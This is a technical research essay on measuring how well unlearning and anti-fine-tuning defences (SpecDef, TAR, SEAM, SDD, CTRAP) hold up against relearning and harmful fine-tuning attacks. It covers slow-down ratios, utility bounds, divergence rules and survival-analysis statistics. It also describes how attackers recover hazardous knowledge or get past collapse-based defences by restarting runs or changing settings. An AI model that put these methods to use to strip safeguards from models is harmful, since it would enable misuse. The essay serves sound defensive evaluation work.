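A slow-down ratio is useless for a target such as 45%, because the undefended model is above it before the attack begins. For such a target, it is better to compare the unlearned model with a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose the model that never had the knowledge needs 500 steps to reach 45% and the unlearned model needs 20. The unlearned model must have kept something that let it reach the target sooner, and the attack is relearning in the strict sense. If both need about 500 steps, the unlearned model is probably learning the material from the beginning.

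The second result could also come from a defence that slows all training, as SpecDef does. An experimenter can check for this by training both models on harmless material that neither has seen. If the defended model is also slow to learn the harmless material, its slowness on hazardous material is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Siddiqui and colleagues studied small image classifiers because retraining them from scratch takes little compute. In one experiment, they trained a network on 50,000 pictures and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network retrained without those 500 recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to a similar score, so by that test they had worked. Further training on only the remaining pictures then raised some of these networks to nearly 100% on the forgotten pictures. The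 same training left the retrained network near 50%, so the remaining pictures couldn't teach the answers by themselves.

They define tamper resistance by this comparison. Let $U$ be the unlearned model, $S$ the model retrained from scratch and $A$ an attack with fixed data and settings. An ideal unlearning method satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(A(U)\big) \leq \mathrm{Acc}\big(A(S)\big)$$

where accuracy is measured on forgotten examples that the attack did not use. The definition allows for some honest learning. When the attack included 10 or 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained network also improved slightly on the others, and an unlearned network may improve by the same amount without failing the test. When the forgotten pictures came from all classes, the retrained network showed no such improvement.

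The choice of test examples also matters. When tested on typical aeroplanes instead of unusual ones, the retrained network recognised almost all of them before any attack, and the unlearned networks behaved much the same. On such examples, it is impossible to tell recovered knowledge from ordinary competence. The equivalent for a language model is a question it can answer from general knowledge, and a benchmark with many of these will make an attack seem to recover more knowledge than it does.

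Retraining a large language model from scratch for each comparison takes too much compute. Researchers can instead invent some facts, teach them to a finished model in an extra round of training, and then make the model unlearn them. The model saved before that round has never seen the facts, so it can serve as the reference. Deeb and Roger did this with random names and birth years. When they ran their attack on a model that had never learned the birth years, it answered at most 31.2% of four-option questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

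Facts taught in an extra round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Two of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested kept the recovery rate below 35% for invented birthdays taught this way, against at least 88% for facts from the original training. They suspect that late fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse, though they had only one dataset of this kind. An invented dataset gives a clean reference, but its results may overstate how well an unlearning method removes knowledge from the original training.

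### Attack data without the answers

Experimenters can also separate relearning from learning without a retrained model, by keeping the answers out of the attack data, as in the Harry Potter test. Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information has gone only if

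$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the answer from the weights. It is zero when the probability distribution of the weights does not depend on the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so they approximated it with the attack behind their recovery rate. Each set of facts had five parts of 157 questions, four for training and one for testing. The sets covered the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, hazardous knowledge and the invented birthdays. Unlearning used plain text, while the attack used multiple-choice questions. They tried six learning rates, kept the best result and averaged over two choices of the test part. The 88% is a share of the original model's accuracy after the same attack, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the accuracy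 before unlearning. Comparing with the attacked original is fairer, because practice with the question format can raise that model's score too.

Deeb and Roger also tested the attack on a model that certainly still contained the knowledge. They first taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that held the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2%, which shows that the attack can recover hidden facts and does not create them. They warn that the attack might still miss facts that a defence hides one by one in separate places.

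The method depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to guarantee. In an early version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack seemed to recover the unlearned information. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and the attack could then no longer recover most of the information for two of the three unlearning methods. For hazardous knowledge, they reduced WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, because the full set contained repeated questions and groups that tested the same skill. They filtered aggressively on purpose, and most of the questions they removed were not really duplicates. Even so, an attack like Rosati and colleagues', which trains and tests on different questions from the unfiltered benchmark, may teach the model some of the test answers directly.

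Besides the Harry Potter test, Hu and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They picked one book by each author, trained the unlearned model only on questions that did not mention that book, and tested whether the model would produce its title. A model that had stopped producing the title "Le Petit Sultan" did so again after training on questions about another book by the same author. Since the author and the title are both invented, the model is very unlikely to have produced the title by chance.

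The test with hazardous biology and cybersecurity used public background articles and generated summaries, which the researchers checked for direct answers. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers from 1 to 10. For one unlearning method, the average grade was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after the attack. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the book titles, because some of the rise may come from restored fluency rather than recovered knowledge. In the paper's printed example, unlearning had left the model writing garbled text. If a model that never had the knowledge were trained on the same articles, its grades would show how much a model can learn from the articles alone.

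Even when attack data exclude the answers, the choice of data affects how quickly knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that data related to the forgotten topic lost most of their advantage when every set received the same number of training steps and the best score at any step was used. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry. The common view that data on the same topic work best had rested largely on BLUR, a benchmark that sorts attack data by how closely they relate to the forgotten topic. BLUR's sets differed in size, and each attack ran for one pass through the data, so the larger sets received more training steps.

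They then compared topic with sentence structure directly. The forgotten facts were the full names of invented authors from TOFU. One attack used other questions about those same authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words. To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and the questions about the right authors 0.23. With all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tested, the similarly worded questions restored more names. After 50 steps of one method, the questions about the right authors restored nothing even after long training, while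 the similarly worded ones brought names back within a few steps. They trace this to the unlearning itself, which had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names.

An earlier result by Hu and colleagues fits this finding. They made a model forget lists of English male names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then tested several kinds of attack data that never mentioned Mark. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time, no better than gibberish. English female names without "Anthony" restored it 20% of the time. The cue therefore worked only in text that resembled the original. This suggests that topic and form both matter, and that neither is enough to predict the result.

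A slow-down ratio therefore depends on the attack data as well as on the defence. Rosati and colleagues trained and tested on multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, which should favour the attacker, judging by Yoon and colleagues' results. An attacker with ordinary biology texts might need many more steps to bring the ELM model to 60%, but the undefended model might need more as well. Researchers would have to attack both models with those texts to find out whether the ratio changes.

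## When a fine-tuned model counts as broken

Fine-tuning can bring back a harmful behaviour while ruining the rest of the model, so experimenters need a rule for when the damage is too great. Published rules differ in what they measure, what threshold they set, and how they treat a model that collapses. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse in the defence's favour, while Hossain and colleagues discard the broken model and look for attack settings that avoid the damage.

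### Four kinds of damage

Papers use "divergence" and "collapse" loosely for several kinds of damage. The crudest is numerical failure, in which a value grows too large for the number format that stores it, the loss becomes infinite or undefined, and training can't continue.

A rising loss is less drastic. It often means that the learning rate is too high for the steepness of the loss. Suppose that along one direction in the space of weights the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the best value and $h$ is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ gives

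$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$, each step overshoots the best value and lands further from it than it started, so the loss keeps growing. Multiplying the curvature $h$ by 10,000 lowers the highest stable learning rate by the same factor. At that lower rate, directions with unchanged curvature need about 10,000 times as many steps. SpecDef exploits this effect. AdamW adjusts its own step sizes, so the exact limit does not carry over, but excessive rates still make training unstable. Rosati and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate persistently and perplexity double at rates above 3 × 10⁻⁵, even without their defence.

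Lost fluency is visible in a model's responses, for example when it repeats one string over and over. The attack isn't always the cause. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models before and after a LoRA attack. The base Mistral-7B model gave four incoherent responses before the attack and none after it, so in this case fine-tuning improved its fluency.

A model can also write fluently but get things wrong. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten options per question, measures this loss of accuracy, though a low score can have other causes. Before any attack, the published TAR model scored about 18% on it, while the same model without TAR scored about 45%. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model gave no letter for the answer, although the prompt asked for one. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade what the responses meant, the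 score rose only to 24%. So TAR had damaged the model's ability to follow the requested format, but most of the drop in score had other causes.

| Damage | Usual sign | What the sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical failure | Infinite or undefined loss | A model that still runs but writes nonsense |
| Rising loss | Training loss that grows or keeps fluctuating | Loss of abilities that the attack data do not exercise |
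| Lost fluency | Higher perplexity on ordinary text, or repetition in the output | Fluent answers with wrong content |
| Lost capability | A lower benchmark score | Abilities that the benchmark does not test |

### Perplexity and exam scores

Rosati and colleagues declare a run diverged when perplexity on WikiText2 reaches twice its starting value. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss $L$, so doubling it means adding a fixed amount to the loss:

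$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_t}{\mathrm{PPL}_0} = e^{L_t - L_0} = 2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L_t - L_0 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A model counts as diverged when its perplexity doubles, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct next token has halved. For example, a model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it starts there, it counts as diverged when its perplexity reaches 16.

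The test takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it throughout a run, and it catches serious damage to fluency. But a factor of two does not correspond to any particular loss of ability. Training on multiple-choice questions could make a model worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles while it still answers questions well. Another model could lose much of its reasoning ability and still stay below the limit.

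Hossain and colleagues use a utility bound instead, a limit on how much general capability an attacked model may lose. If $A_0$ is the accuracy on MMLU-Pro before the attack and $A$ the accuracy after it, an attack counts only if

$$\frac{A_0 - A}{A_0} \leq 0.10$$

The bound is relative, so the permitted loss depends on the starting score. Qwen3-8B starts at 59% and may fall to 53.1%, a loss of about 33 correct answers on the 560 questions. The published TAR model starts at 18% and may fall only to 16.2%, a loss of about ten. The standard error of a score of 18% on 560 questions is 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 1.8 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this error, but whether an attack on the TAR model qualifies could still depend on chance.

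The bound is uninformative when the defence has already broken the model. Two defences that Hossain and colleagues applied, CTRL (which trains on rewritten data) and T-Vaccine (which applies Vaccine's method to selected layers), cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. After CTRL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct copied answers from the examples in the prompt or repeated the word "assistant". An attack on such a model can easily stay within the bound because the model has no measurable ability left to lose.

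Also comparing the attacked model with the undefended model reveals this damage. If the TAR model fell to 16.2%, it would be 10% below its own starting score but 64% below the undefended model's. The perplexity rule has the same weakness in principle, because a defence that raises perplexity before release also raises the level at which the attacked model counts as broken. SpecDef does not benefit from this, because it changed perplexity by at most 0.02 before the attack, even with α at one billion.

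Whether MMLU-Pro is a good measure of a model's usefulness depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Hossain and colleagues checked other benchmarks on 48 combinations of model and attack. In the 28 where MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, measures of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable stand-in for general usefulness. But changes on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, did not correlate with changes on MMLU-Pro. If the attacker wants help with biology, the MMLU-Pro bound may exclude useful models and admit useless ones.

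Hossain and colleagues accept that not every attacker needs to preserve general capability. They impose the bound mainly to guard against attacks that raise the harmfulness score without producing a model capable of doing harm.

### Relaxing or removing the utility bound

To test how much the bound matters, Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful version of each model with a permitted drop of 10%, with a permitted drop of 20%, and with no limit. Relaxing the bound from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness they found, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Those two models therefore look more resistant under the stricter bound, even though the models and attacks are the same.

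Removing the bound altogether, rather than relaxing it, did much more damage. When all of Qwen3-8B's weights were trained on harmful data, the version with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before training. The 20% bound would have required it to stay above 47%. Measured above the 10% expected from guessing, the model kept 8 of its original 49 points, about a sixth.

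StrongREJECT had still ranked this version as the most harmful, even though its scores are supposed to reflect how specific and convincing an answer is. An automatic judge can evidently rate answers as specific and convincing even when the model has lost most of its general ability. This is a good reason to have a utility bound, but it doesn't show that the bound should be 10%.

Reporting results at several bounds shows how far the conclusion depends on the choice of bound. A scatter plot gives more detail, because readers can apply any bound they like and see whether the most harmful models lie just inside it or far beyond it. Hossain and colleagues, for example, plotted all 70 attempts at a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by harmfulness and MMLU-Pro score.

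### Broken text that scores as harmful

The harmfulness score can be wrong when a model breaks. Rosati and colleagues warn that their classifier sometimes flags repeated or disfluent text as harmful. The classifier is a small model trained on BeaverTails, and it scores every response from harmless to harmful, with no category for nonsense. Garbled text differs from ordinary answers, so its score may mean very little. The attack probably makes the error more likely, because a model trained on harmful answers may keep repeating words from them after it can no longer form sentences.

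An entry for RepNoise shows the error at work. RepNoise is an older defence that pushes the internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. With SpecDef added at α = 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the result is

16 ± 11 (0.584 ± 0.304)‡

All three runs diverged, yet with this mean and standard deviation, their highest harmfulness score must be at least 0.76. So at least one model that failed the perplexity test scored well above the 60% target for harmfulness. The error can also go the other way. When α was one million, all the runs on Llama-3.1-8B also diverged, but their mean harmfulness scores were between 0.02 and 0.05.

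This is less of a problem in relearning experiments that use multiple-choice questions. A collapsed model picks answers roughly at random or doesn't pick any, so its accuracy falls to around 25% or below. A score above 60% is therefore good evidence that the model still works well enough to answer the questions. In a harmful fine-tuning experiment, the same score needs a fluency check, and preferably a person should also read some of the responses.

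Rosati and colleagues use the daggers to check fluency. They treat a high harmfulness score without a dagger as fluent harmful output, and any score with a dagger as a defence through collapse. That reading works for a single run, but the table prints one dagger for a group of three runs, which means only that at least one of them diverged.

### Reading cells with a dagger

One such cell comes from the harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with SpecDef at α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶:

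33 ± 15 (0.674 ± 0.044)†

Without SpecDef, the same attack took 293 steps on average. The three runs must have taken 20, 30 and 50 steps, the only multiples of ten that fit 33 ± 15. Their scores are close enough together that none can be below 0.62, so all three ended above the target. At least one also diverged, but not all three, because the cell would then carry a double dagger. So at least one run passed the target with its perplexity still below the limit. By the paper's criteria, that run was a successful attack, and it took at most 50 steps.

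The cell is therefore evidence that a defence made an attack faster. Rosati and colleagues expect this at small values of α, which they say are not meant to protect the model. SpecDef enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as the steps don't become unstable. RepNoise is a cleaner example because no run diverged. Without SpecDef, the RepNoise model reached a harmfulness of only 0.098 after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, it passed the target after 40 steps on average.

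The paper does not interpret such cells consistently. For gpt-oss-20b with α = 1,000 and a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the entry is 16 ± 4 (0.67 ± 0.04)†, compared with 580 steps without SpecDef. The pattern is the same as in the Llama cell, but here the paper concludes that the defence "fails to prevent convergence". That is the better reading of both cells, because an attacker needs only one run to produce a usable model, even if others collapse.

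Raising α does not immediately remove the difficulty. At α = 10,000 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the entry for harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B is 10 (0.284 ± 0.431)†. Since scores can't be negative, one run must have scored about 0.78 and the other two below 0.08, so no run was close to the mean. The two low-scoring runs must have stopped at step 10 because their perplexity had doubled. The single dagger then implies that the third run had not diverged. It reached about 78% harmfulness in 10 steps, compared with an average of 96 steps without SpecDef. Perhaps its text was already deteriorating and the classifier misjudged it, but we can't tell from the published numbers. At α = one million, all three runs diverged at every learning rate.

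Divergence need not come from the defence at all. Rosati and colleagues also attacked with Sophia, an optimiser that adapts its steps to an estimate of the curvature. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, they report

36 ± 28 (0.58 ± 0.13)†

for α = 1, which means that SpecDef had changed nothing. At least one run diverged anyway. With α at 1,000, all three did. The defence may have added to the instability, but it can't take credit for every collapse in that column. The comparison is much clearer at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, where no run diverged at α = 1 and all of them diverged at α = 1,000. A divergence rate needs an undefended reference just as a step count does, with the same optimiser and the same learning rate.

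The cells in which SpecDef looks strongest have a different limitation. In the relearning experiment at α = 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the entry is

10 (0.195 ± 0.065)‡

The accuracy of 19.5%, close to the unlearned model's starting 20.4%, is little evidence that the defence kept the knowledge from returning, because the run stopped at step 10, when the learning rate was still rising. If the warm-up lasted 51 steps, the rate had reached only about a fifth of the value in the column heading. At the same setting, the ELM model without SpecDef needed 120 steps to reach the target, so a model would probably recover little by step 10 with or without a defence.

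The entry therefore can't show whether the knowledge would have returned in a run that stayed stable for several hundred steps. To find out, an experimenter would have to lower the learning rate until the model no longer breaks, then keep training. That rate could be below the published range, because Rosati and colleagues set the range's lower limit by what an ordinary model could learn. SpecDef enlarges the gradients, so a rate too low for an ordinary model could be high enough for a defended one.

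### Collapse as a defence

Some developers want harmful fine-tuning to destroy the model. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2023) by Henderson and colleagues. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes the aim of that work as finding weights that remain easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks but hard to fine-tune for a harmful one. By that description, the model mostly resists harmful training rather than breaking down, and Zloczower and colleagues class the method among defences that block harmful learning. Later work tried to make the model actually break down.

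The argument for counting collapse as a success for the defence is that an attacker has no use for a broken model. Rosati and colleagues credit this rule to Henderson and colleagues. Zloczower and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful only if the model both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, so a defence can succeed by preventing either.

Three recent defences try to tie harmful learning to a loss of capability:

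- **SEAM**, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains the model so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step away from good performance on harmless tasks.
- **SDD** trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated harmless text. Training it to give relevant harmful answers is then supposed to damage its ability to follow instructions in general.
- **CTRAP** simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

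SEAM's mechanism shows what such a defence can and can't promise. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on harmless data. An attacker's step changes the harmless loss by approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_a^{\top} g_b$$

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, the right-hand side is positive, and performance on harmless tasks gets worse. The same step lowers the harmful loss by about $\eta\lVert g_a\rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the damage per unit of harmful progress:

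$$\frac{-g_a^{\top} g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}$$

The learning rate cancels out, so in this approximation lowering it causes the same damage to the model for the same progress by the attacker, spread over more steps. If so, this works better against a cautious attacker than a defence that only becomes unstable at high learning rates. But the approximation holds only near the weights at which SEAM trained the gradients to oppose each other, and only for training data whose gradient resembles $g_a$. Zloczower and colleagues object that nothing keeps the gradients opposed once the attacker has moved the weights elsewhere. They did not test SEAM, so for this method their objection is still a prediction.

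Wang and colleagues recognise that an attack that needs only a few steps may stop before it damages the model enough to matter. They therefore also raise the harmful loss before release, so that the attack takes longer and does more damage. They report that weak attacks leave SEAM models with little harmful behaviour and strong attacks make them collapse, which they call a "no-win situation" for the attacker. To support this claim, experimenters must test settings between weak and strong and show that none produces a model that is both harmful and capable.

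Independent tests of the other two methods are less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues applied SDD with its default settings to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then searched over attack settings for each model. The search found attacks that avoided the collapse that SDD is meant to cause. Under the 10% utility bound, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

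Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP on Zephyr-7B. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while average accuracy on four capability benchmarks fell from 0.574 to 0.501. Whether this drop in accuracy counts as self-destruction depends on how large a loss the bound allows. The relative loss is 12.7%, so the attack fails under a 10% bound and succeeds under a 20% bound. If guessing would score about 0.25 on these benchmarks, the model lost nearly 23% of its above-chance accuracy, and the attack fails under both bounds. By either measure, the model kept most of its ability and fell well short of the collapse CTRAP was designed to cause.

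The main objection to counting collapse as a defence is that it destroys only the copy under attack. The attacker still has the original download and can start again with a lower learning rate, a different optimiser or a different data order. An attacker who saves the weights regularly can also go back to a version from before the collapse. Rosati and colleagues call a model unusable when both its harmfulness and its perplexity are high, arguing that further training would damage it more. But an attacker who has reached the target has no reason to keep training.

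A short calculation shows how much a collapse costs. Suppose each attempt takes $c$ steps and a fraction $q$ of attempts collapse, independently of one another. The expected number of steps until one succeeds is

$$\frac{c}{1-q}$$

If nine attempts in ten collapse, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to succeed. The defence does slow the attack, but if each attempt lasts only ten steps, the expected total is still just 100 steps. In the cell where two of three runs collapsed and one passed the target, all at step 10, a collapse rate of two in three gives an expected total of 30 steps, less than a third of the 96 needed without SpecDef.

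That estimate assumes that each new attempt is independent of earlier ones, which may be wrong for SpecDef. Each seed also fixed SpecDef's choice of layers, which an attacker can't change after release. The three runs may represent one weakly protected model and two well-protected ones. In that case, restarting the attack would not help against the well-protected models, but a developer couldn't be sure of releasing one of those. Using separate seeds for the defence and the attack would distinguish these explanations.

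In the relearning experiment with α at 10,000, SpecDef models collapsed in every run at all five learning rates. This partly answers the objection about gentler settings and is much better evidence than a collapse at one rate, but it covers only the optimiser and settings tested. It also doesn't cover an informed attacker who undoes SpecDef by adding layers, which Rosati and colleagues prove takes only a linear increase in model size.

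A user may weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. Such a user is unlikely to search through dozens of settings for one that keeps the harmful behaviour, so collapse does protect against this kind of misuse. Rosati and colleagues present SpecDef as useful mainly in such cases. But SpecDef blocks training on all data, so the user loses the harmless adaptation as well. Wang and colleagues aim to avoid this, and they check by fine-tuning their defended models on four ordinary tasks. Any defence that relies on collapse needs the same check, because a model that breaks under all training also passes every test of resistance to harmful training.

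## Stopping rules and runs that never reach the target

A fine-tuning run can end when the model reaches the target score, diverges, or hits the step cap. Rosati and colleagues average the step at which each of three runs ended, regardless of why it ended. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, their relearning table therefore lists 10 steps for both the undefended model, which had passed the target by then, and SpecDef at α = 10,000, which had collapsed.

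The value of 510 for RepNoise at 10⁻⁶ is only a lower bound, because all three runs hit the cap before reaching the target. The mean of an exact time and a lower bound is also a lower bound. If the mean also includes the step at which a model collapsed, it is neither a bound nor an estimate of how long the attack takes.

### Censoring and competing events

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, treats runs that hit the cap differently from runs that diverge. A run that hits the cap is censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that the event had not happened by then. A run cut short by a server failure is also censored, at the step it had reached. Divergence is a competing event, meaning one that happens first and rules out the event of interest.

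The same distinction arises in medical research. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains it with a study of cancer diagnoses. A patient who drops out of the study may still develop cancer later without the researchers knowing, but a patient who has died can't. According to the tutorial, treating a death as a dropout is a common mistake.

Divergence resembles death but may not be permanent, since a broken model's perplexity might fall again if training continued. Rosati and colleagues end the run at divergence, so nobody knows how often this would happen. But a model that has just collapsed is clearly less likely to reach the target than a healthy one at the same step, so ordinary censoring is the wrong treatment.

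A run can also reach the target and diverge at the same check, as at least one run did in the harmful fine-tuning cell 33 ± 15 (0.674 ± 0.044)†. Since checks were ten steps apart, the model may have reached the target while its perplexity was still acceptable, or only after it diverged. A paper therefore has to state which outcome counts when a run meets both stopping rules. Rosati and colleagues count such a run as a collapse.

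### The runs behind two cells

The method used earlier to recover individual runs from a mean and standard deviation also works for table cells whose runs had different outcomes. The results below are calculated from published figures and are not data that Rosati and colleagues released. As before, the calculation assumes that measurements were taken every ten steps and that step counts were truncated to whole numbers. It also assumes sample standard deviations, which divide the sum of squared deviations by two when there are three runs.

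This entry is for the ELM model with SpecDef at α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶:

176 ± 288 (0.424 ± 0.098)†

The mean of 176 has its decimals cut off, so the three runs took between 528 and 531 steps in total. The step counts are multiples of ten, so the total is 530. The only counts up to the cap with that total and the right spread are 510, 10 and 10, which have a standard deviation of 288.7.

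The scores show how the short runs ended. When three values have mean $m$ and sample standard deviation $s$, none of them can be far from the mean:

$$|x_i - m| \leq \frac{2s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.15\,s$$

The highest possible accuracy here is about 0.424 + 1.15 × 0.098, or 54%. No run reached 60%, so both short runs must have stopped because their perplexity had doubled. The single dagger means that not every run diverged, so the long run must have hit the cap.

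None of the three attacks succeeded, so the runs don't support any slow-down ratio. A reader who compares the mean of 176 with the 120 steps that the same attack needed without SpecDef would wrongly conclude that SpecDef made the attack take about 50% more steps.

The other cell is for GradDiff, an unlearning method that makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text while training it to stay good at ordinary text. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the entry is

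223 ± 248 (0.574 ± 0.067)

The three runs must total 670 steps. Three sets of step counts fit: 510, 80 and 80; 510, 70 and 90; and 500, 150 and 20. The published mean accuracy of 57.4% rules out the last set. There is no dagger, so no run diverged, and any run that ended before step 510 must have reached the target. All three runs in the last set ended before then, so their mean accuracy would be at least 60%. One run therefore hit the 510-step cap, and the other two reached the target after 70 to 90 steps.

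Judging by the scores, the capped run ended at about 50% accuracy, close to the 50.98% that Rosati and colleagues report for their base model before unlearning. It had regained roughly the accuracy it lost in unlearning but did not reach the target. None of the three runs took close to 223 steps.

Rosati and colleagues also attacked GradDiff at this learning rate as a baseline for SpecDef, and reported 126 ± 30 steps. The only three step counts that fit this entry are 100, 120 and 160, all from successful runs. The attack was much faster than in the other experiment by the mean but slower by the median, which was 120 steps instead of 80 or 90. The two measures disagree because a single capped run raised the other experiment's mean.

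### Success by a given step

The simplest remedy is to report how many runs reached the target, how many diverged and how many hit the cap. These counts would be 2, 0 and 1 for GradDiff, and 0, 2 and 1 for the SpecDef cell. The daggers show part of this, but they don't distinguish one diverged run from two, and nothing marks a capped run in a mixed cell.

Counts don't show how long runs took to reach the target, so a report can also give the share of all runs, including diverged and capped ones, that had reached it by a given step. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to comparing optimisation algorithms, plots this share against the number of steps for the same reason. The curve levels off at the share of runs that ever succeeded, so a reader can see both how fast the attack works and how often.

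The calculation gets harder when some runs stop early for unrelated reasons. In an invented set of ten runs capped at 500 steps, four reach the target, three diverge, two hit the cap, and one stops at step 200 because a server fails.

| Step | Runs going just before | What happened | Share neither successful nor diverged | Share that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | One diverged | 0.90 | 0 |
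| 40 | 9 | One reached the target | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 8 | One diverged | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 7 | One reached the target | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 6 | One reached the target | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 150 | 5 | One diverged | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 4 | The server failed | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 3 | One reached the target | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 2 | Two hit the cap | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The mean of the runs' last steps is 192, which has the same defects as the 176 above. Three of the ten runs had succeeded by step 100, and the only uncertainty in that figure comes from the small number of runs. The data are incomplete after step 200 because nobody knows what the interrupted run would have done.

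The fourth column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to deal with such gaps. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a study of side effects after prostate cancer treatment, gives the formula:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $t_j$ are the steps where events happened, $d_j$ is the number of events at that step and $n_j$ is the number of runs still going just before it. In the fourth column, success and divergence both count as events. At step 300, one of the three remaining runs succeeds, so the estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.40 × 2/3, or 0.27. The interrupted run is no longer counted in $n_j$, and the estimate assumes it would have fared like the three runs that outlasted it.

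This is reasonable if the interruption was unrelated to how the run was going. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) calls this assumption non-informative censoring. A server failure or a step cap fixed in advance satisfies it, but an experimenter's decision to abandon a run that looks hopeless does not.

The last column is the cumulative incidence of success, the estimated probability that a run has reached the target by step $t$:

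$$\hat{F}(t) = \sum_{t_j \leq t} \hat{S}(t_{j-1})\,\frac{s_j}{n_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the number of successes at step $t_j$ and $\hat{S}(t_{j-1})$ is the share of runs that had neither succeeded nor diverged before it. At step 300, the estimate rises by 0.40 × 1/3, or 0.13, and reaches 0.43. The same sum for divergence gives 0.30. Together with the 0.27 still unresolved at the cap, the shares add up to 1. If no run is interrupted before the cap, the formula reduces to the number of successes by step $t$ divided by the number of runs, and nobody needs software to calculate it.

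### Why divergence is not ordinary censoring

An experimenter who has heard of Kaplan–Meier may be tempted to apply it to success alone and enter every other ending as censored. On the ten runs, that gives

$$1 - \frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{3} \approx 0.58$$

as the probability of success by step 500, compared with a cumulative incidence of 0.43. The error comes from the three diverged runs. The formula passes their share on to the runs still going, as though the broken models would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as the healthy ones.

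The error becomes very large when runs collapse often. Suppose two of three runs diverge at step 10 and the third reaches the target at step 300. Because only the third run is left at step 300, this method estimates that every attack succeeds by then, although only one in three did. A defence that works by making models collapse would therefore look useless under this method.

One could defend the figure of 0.58 as an answer to a different question, which is whether the knowledge would come back if the model didn't break. That would be worth knowing for a defence like SpecDef. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, which applies these methods to patients on dialysis, notes that researchers have read such estimates as describing an ideal world without the competing events.

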